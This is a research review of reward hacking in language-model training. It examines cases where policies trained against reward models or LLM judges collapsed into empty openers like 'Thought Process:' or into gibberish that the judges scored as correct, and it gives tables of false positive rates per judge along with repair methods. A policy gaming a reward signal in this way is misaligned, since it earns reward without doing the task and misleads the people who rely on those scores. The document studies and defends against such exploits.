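The experiment also includes something close to the junk test. The RRM method trains on responses taken from other prompts, which nobody optimised to fool the model. It kept policy training fairly stable, though not as well as Adv-RM did, so generic training seems to fix some of the faults that policies exploit. This evidence is indirect, because the comparison measures the stability of policy training. Running the Adv-RM attack on the RRM-trained model would show directly whether generic examples remove the same faults.

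If training on generic junk stops a reward model from scoring the gibberish highly, the original fault could still have been specific, because training can generalise beyond its examples. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give similar scores to paraphrases, and it also became more robust to quite different transformations. Junk training might likewise remove a specific fault by changing how the model treats many kinds of text. A failure is easier to interpret. If the model has learned to score random tokens, scrambled prose and repeated fragments low, but still scores the old gibberish above GPT-5's answers, then a general weakness on strange text can't explain that score.

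Zhang and colleagues leave retraining on their gibberish to future work. Tamber and colleagues have tried a broader version, training reward models on several types of attack at once. Policies trained against those models stayed closer to the starting policy per token, and a language-model judge preferred their answers. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang search for errors without a second reward model. They use the reward model's own scores to guide a language model toward responses that the reward model misjudges, then use those responses to improve it. Nothing in this method steers it away from errors that other reward models share, so testing the responses on those models would be a fair test of transfer.

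## Faults that ordinary training finds

A reward model can have a fault that no policy ever exploits. Zhang and colleagues showed that high-scoring gibberish exists, but they scrambled the policy's text and trained without a KL penalty, so their result doesn't show whether a normal training run would produce it. Ordinary training starts from fluent answers and moves in small steps toward whatever scores higher. It finds a fault only if the policy happens to write a response that exploits it, or if scores rise gradually on the way to such a response. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from training runs that went wrong by accident.

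### A policy that stopped answering

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe such a run in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a policy, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer reasoning questions, and a larger language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged its responses. The judge read the question, the known correct answer and the policy's response, then replied yes or no depending on whether the response matched the correct answer. The reward was 1 for yes and 0 for no.

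During training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The finished policy answered 94% of 5,000 new questions with only "Thought Process:" and another 3% with only "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these empty replies as correct.

This run had a small KL penalty, 0.01 per nat, which offers little protection against such a short reply. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that the original model opens one answer in ten with "Thought Process:" and then stops there one time in ten thousand. A policy that always gives this reply has a KL divergence of −log(10⁻⁵), or about 11.5 nats. The penalty is then about 0.12 points, while the reward is about 0.9. At the same rate, the penalty for the 133-token string that Kwa and colleagues found by search would be more than 13 points, which exceeds the maximum reward of 1. A mild penalty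 can therefore prevent a policy from producing long gibberish but still allow it to stop answering.

The model is also more likely to produce a short reply by chance. The run used 30,000 questions with four responses each, or 120,000 responses. Each reward makes the bare opening more common, but even without that increase, it would appear about once in the run at the hypothetical rate of one in 100,000.

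### Which empty replies work

After the collapsed run, Zhao and colleagues submitted ten trivial replies to a range of judges on about 18,000 questions from five datasets. They measured the false positive rate, the share of questions on which a judge accepts a reply that contains no answer. The table gives some of the rates for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Reply | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o | Claude 4 Sonnet |
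| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A blank space | 89.0% | 88.5% | 35.9% | 14.8% |
| A comma | 86.6% | 87.8% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| A colon | 90.8% | 89.2% | 24.4% | 15.0% |
| "Thought process:" | 90.9% | 86.5% | 21.1% | 2.6% |
| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 90.8% | 86.6% | 53.6% | 6.4% |
| "Solution" | 90.5% | 82.2% | 40.1% | 5.9% |
| "Solution" in Spanish | 83.6% | 77.9% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
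| "Solution" in Japanese | 77.2% | 63.4% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Over all replies and question sets, the averages were 66.8% for Qwen, 80.6% for Llama, 14.6% for GPT-4o and 12.4% for Claude. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may behave differently.

The Qwen and Llama judges accept replies that contain no answer, even though they can usually distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On VerifyBench, a benchmark of ordinary responses with human labels, the Qwen judge was right 94.3% of the time and the Llama judge 92.5%, so general leniency doesn't explain the high rates.

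The judges appear to have different faults. On these problems, the Qwen and Llama judges accepted nearly every empty reply, so they seem to overrate very short text in general, but not longer text. If so, the words "Thought Process:" don't matter in themselves, and the policy may have settled on them just because its answers often started that way. GPT-4o was far more selective. It accepted a blank space more than a hundred times as often as a comma, so its fault must concern particular replies.

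The natural control is a meaningless string of similar length that nobody chose for its effect. The researchers came close to this with a test of near neighbours. They collected about 1.5 million short sentences and words, used a separate language model to find those closest in meaning to three of the trivial replies, and picked two of the five closest at random for each. They did not consult the judge when choosing. GPT-4o's false positive rates on GSM8K were:

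| Original reply | Rate | Neighbours | Rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Thought process:" | 21.1% | "mental process", "Thought experiment" | 16.1%, 4.8% |
| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 53.6% | "Let me solve it step by step.", "Let's do this step by step." | 42.8%, 50.0% |
| "Solution" | 40.1% | "Solution:", "The solution" | 36.6%, 7.6% |

Rewording the longest reply made little difference, so GPT-4o's fault covers a family of similar sentences. But "The solution" did much worse than "Solution:", although the two mean nearly the same thing. Whether the text looks like the start of a worked answer seems to matter more than its topic.

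All of these neighbours resemble a reply already known to work. Zhao and colleagues did not test random short strings or unrelated words such as "Tuesday", so their study can't show how specific the fault is. Testing ten unrelated words, each as a separate reply to every GSM8K problem, would take only about 13,000 judgments. If the Qwen judge accepted 90% of those too, its fault would be that it accepts replies with no answer, with their wording hardly mattering.

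The researchers suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and compare the correct answer with their own solution, ignoring the response. Some evidence supports this. When the researchers removed the question from the judge's instructions, the average rate at which the Qwen judge accepted empty replies on GSM8K fell from 87.6% to zero. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so something else must contribute there. A judge that completely ignored the response would accept every empty reply equally often, but on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the Qwen judge's rates ranged from 12.9% to 90.9% depending on the reply.

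### Retraining on first sentences

To repair the fault, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer 20,000 questions step by step. They kept only the first sentence of each answer, which usually introduces the solution without carrying out any of it, and labelled it as wrong. They added these examples to 160,000 ordinary ones and trained a judge on the combined set. The control is an earlier judge, Multi-sub RM, trained from the same base model on only the 160,000 ordinary examples.

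| Judge | Average false positive rate | Highest rate for any reply and question set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no training as a judge | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Multi-sub RM, 160,000 ordinary examples | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B, with 20,000 first sentences added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Only the middle row shows that most of the drop happened without the first sentences, although the untrained model's different instructions may account for part of it. Adding the sentences mattered mainly on NaturalReasoning, where the average rate fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. On the other four question sets, the control judge already averaged 0.1% or less.

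None of the ten test replies appeared in the new examples, and some looked nothing like them. On NaturalReasoning, the rate for a blank space fell from 11.5% to 0.1%, and for a colon from 11.0% to 2.9%. The retrained judge had apparently learned something more general than a list of bad openings. It may have learned to check whether the response contains an answer, or to reject anything short. Accuracy on VerifyBench hardly changed, at 94.5% compared with 95.0%, so the judge wasn't generally rejecting good responses. A correct answer with no working, such as "42", would be a sharper control, because a judge that had learned to reject short text would reject it.

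The most informative test of reachability would be to train a new policy against the repaired judge, which the researchers don't report doing. A low rate on ten known replies doesn't show whether training would find another.

### Gibberish without scrambling

Empty replies are readable, and a policy can produce them just by stopping early. Ordinary training can also lead a policy to produce gibberish, as Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They trained a policy on mathematics problems and checked its answers in two steps. A program compared the policy's final answer with the correct one, and if the program found no match, a small language model, called a verifier, judged the answer again.

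The researchers fine-tuned one verifier to make it more accurate. On ordinary answers, it then accepted 62% of the correct ones that the program had missed, up from 49%. But after about 450 training steps, the policy's reward jumped while a separate check by GPT-4o showed true performance falling. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long stretches of meaningless text. The same verifier also failed after about 400 steps on another mathematics set and after about 200 on general science questions.

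The policy produced the gibberish itself, without anyone scrambling its text. But the researchers had set the KL penalty to zero, so the result doesn't show that a policy would reach gibberish with a penalty in place.

Huang and colleagues also tested verifiers directly, by submitting prepared symbols and gibberish as answers to 471 problems. They modelled these on what the policy had produced. The comparison with training is surprising:

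| Verifier | Accepted symbols | Accepted gibberish | Exploited during training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, before fine-tuning | 23.6% | 20.8% | No |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 29.5% | 10.6% | Yes |
| xVerify 3B, which gives a verdict without reasoning first | 0.2% | 0.0% | No |

Fine-tuning the verifier halved its acceptance of prepared gibberish, yet the policy exploited only the fine-tuned verifier. The acceptance rate on prepared samples is therefore a poor guide to whether a policy will exploit a verifier during training, although xVerify had near-zero rates and its training run showed no exploitation. The researchers suggest that their policy was too weak to exploit the original verifier and that a stronger policy might succeed.

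A training run may also avoid collapse by luck. In *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025), some runs collapsed into outputs that the judge wrongly accepted, while other runs with the same judge did not. One clean run is therefore weak evidence of safety. With zero collapses in one run, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that the next run collapses is 95%.

GPT-4o may also have missed some of the exploitation. Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted a bare colon as an answer to 10% of the problems from MATH, another set of competition problems. The instructions differed, but if GPT-4o made the same mistake here, true performance was even lower than its check indicated.

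### Models that score reasoning steps

*Reward Under Attack* compares what a fault in a process reward model looks like under three levels of increasing pressure: direct testing, search and ordinary training. The models' scores run from 0 to 1.

At the first level, the researchers edited existing solutions or their questions and measured the change in reward. The harmless edits are a control for the harmful ones because they show how much the reward moves when only the wording changes.

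| Edit | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solution rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Solution paired with another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |

Both models' scores hardly changed after harmless edits and changed unevenly after harmful ones. Skywork barely penalised a false assumption. The paper's discussion describes Skywork as reliably penalising mismatched questions, with a typical drop of about 0.8, which is hard to reconcile with the average drop of 0.20.

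Only the second level, the search for token strings, uses random tokens. The researchers compared the volume under the surface of rewards around each kind of string, where a larger volume means that more neighbouring strings score well. On the smaller Skywork model, the volume around 100 searched tokens was 2.2 times as large as around random ones. On the Qwen model it was 3.7 times as large, even though the searched tokens lowered the reward on new problems, so a large volume does not prove that the attack works.

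At the third level, the researchers trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on 2024 AIME problems with only the process reward model's score as its reward. The abstract's figures, rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, combine two runs. With the smaller Skywork reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With the Qwen reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero.

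AIME sets 30 problems a year, so an accuracy of 3–4% is about one problem, and a policy this small could solve almost none of them to begin with. The result shows that the reward rose without a matching gain in accuracy. The choice of problems also made exploitation more likely, because a policy that can't find correct answers can raise its score only through exploits. A run on easier problems would show whether a policy still uses exploits when it could earn the reward with correct answers.

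In the Qwen run, the policy ended up answering everything with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Zhao and colleagues saw almost the same sentence in their collapsed run, although the two rewards worked quite differently. The Qwen process reward model scores steps for errors, and a solution's reward is the score of its worst step. A sentence that does no mathematics contains no wrong step, so the model's score was arguably correct, and the fault lay in using the worst step's score as the whole reward. The similar results from two separate runs are good evidence that training can easily reach this kind of reply. However, both policies and both judges belong to the Qwen family, so a shared tendency to open answers this way may have contributed.

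### What the 43% measures

The Skywork run produced elaborate but wrong solutions. To find out how much of the higher reward came from style, the researchers rephrased the trained policy's solutions to 2025 AIME problems without changing the mathematics, then scored them again.

| Solutions | Average reward |
| --- | --- |
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, solutions rephrased | 0.472 |

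Training raised the reward from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, a loss of 0.169, or 43% of the gain. *Reward Under Attack* attributes that 43% to style.

The figure depends on two controls, the untrained policy's solutions and the rephrased copies. A random baseline wouldn't have helped, because measuring the share due to style requires comparing solutions with the same mathematics.

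The missing control is a rephrased version of the untrained policy's solutions, since rephrasing might change the reward of any solution, optimised or not. If it lowered the untrained policy's reward by 0.05, the share due to learned style would be (0.169 − 0.05) / 0.395, or 30%. If it raised that reward by 0.05, the share would be 55%. The first level offers a rough substitute. Rephrasing ordinary solutions there lowered Skywork's reward by 0.02 on average, which would make the share 38%. But the 0.02 comes from the 7-billion-parameter model and different problems, whereas the training run used the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

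Much of the other 57% of the gain, which survived rephrasing, was probably exploitation too, since accuracy on the training problems was near zero. Rephrasing changes the wording but can preserve the number of steps, the layout and how sophisticated the mathematics looks, and a policy can also exploit those.

### Controls for readable faults

Readable exploits need different controls from gibberish. Suppose a policy learns to write long, confident solutions full of unnecessary algebra, and these outscore correct ones. Random tokens would almost certainly score far lower, but they would also score far lower than any ordinary essay, so the comparison would only confirm that the reward model scores English above noise. A low score for random text can therefore make it look as if the policy has found a specific flaw, when the reward model simply scores a common style too highly.

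The right control is unoptimised text in the trained policy's style. For the Skywork run, a researcher could take wrong solutions from the untrained policy and have another language model rewrite them in that style, keeping the mathematics, the length and the number of steps the same. If their average reward rose from 0.25 to nearly 0.64, style alone would be enough to earn the higher reward, and any policy that picked it up would benefit. If the average hardly changed, training would have found a narrower feature than the style a reader notices. The control should also include ordinary wrong answers in the original plain style, to measure how often the reward model makes mistakes when no policy is exploiting it.

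Text sampled from the policy before training is especially useful because training starts from these responses. A developer could sample 100,000 of them, pick out the wrong ones that earn a high reward, and count them by type. If an exploit already appears a few times, the algorithm will reinforce it whenever it comes up. An exploit that never appears could still emerge later if the scores rise gradually toward it, so the developer should repeat the count on copies of the policy saved during training. That would also catch gibberish like that seen by Huang and colleagues, for which random text of the same length remains a sensible control.
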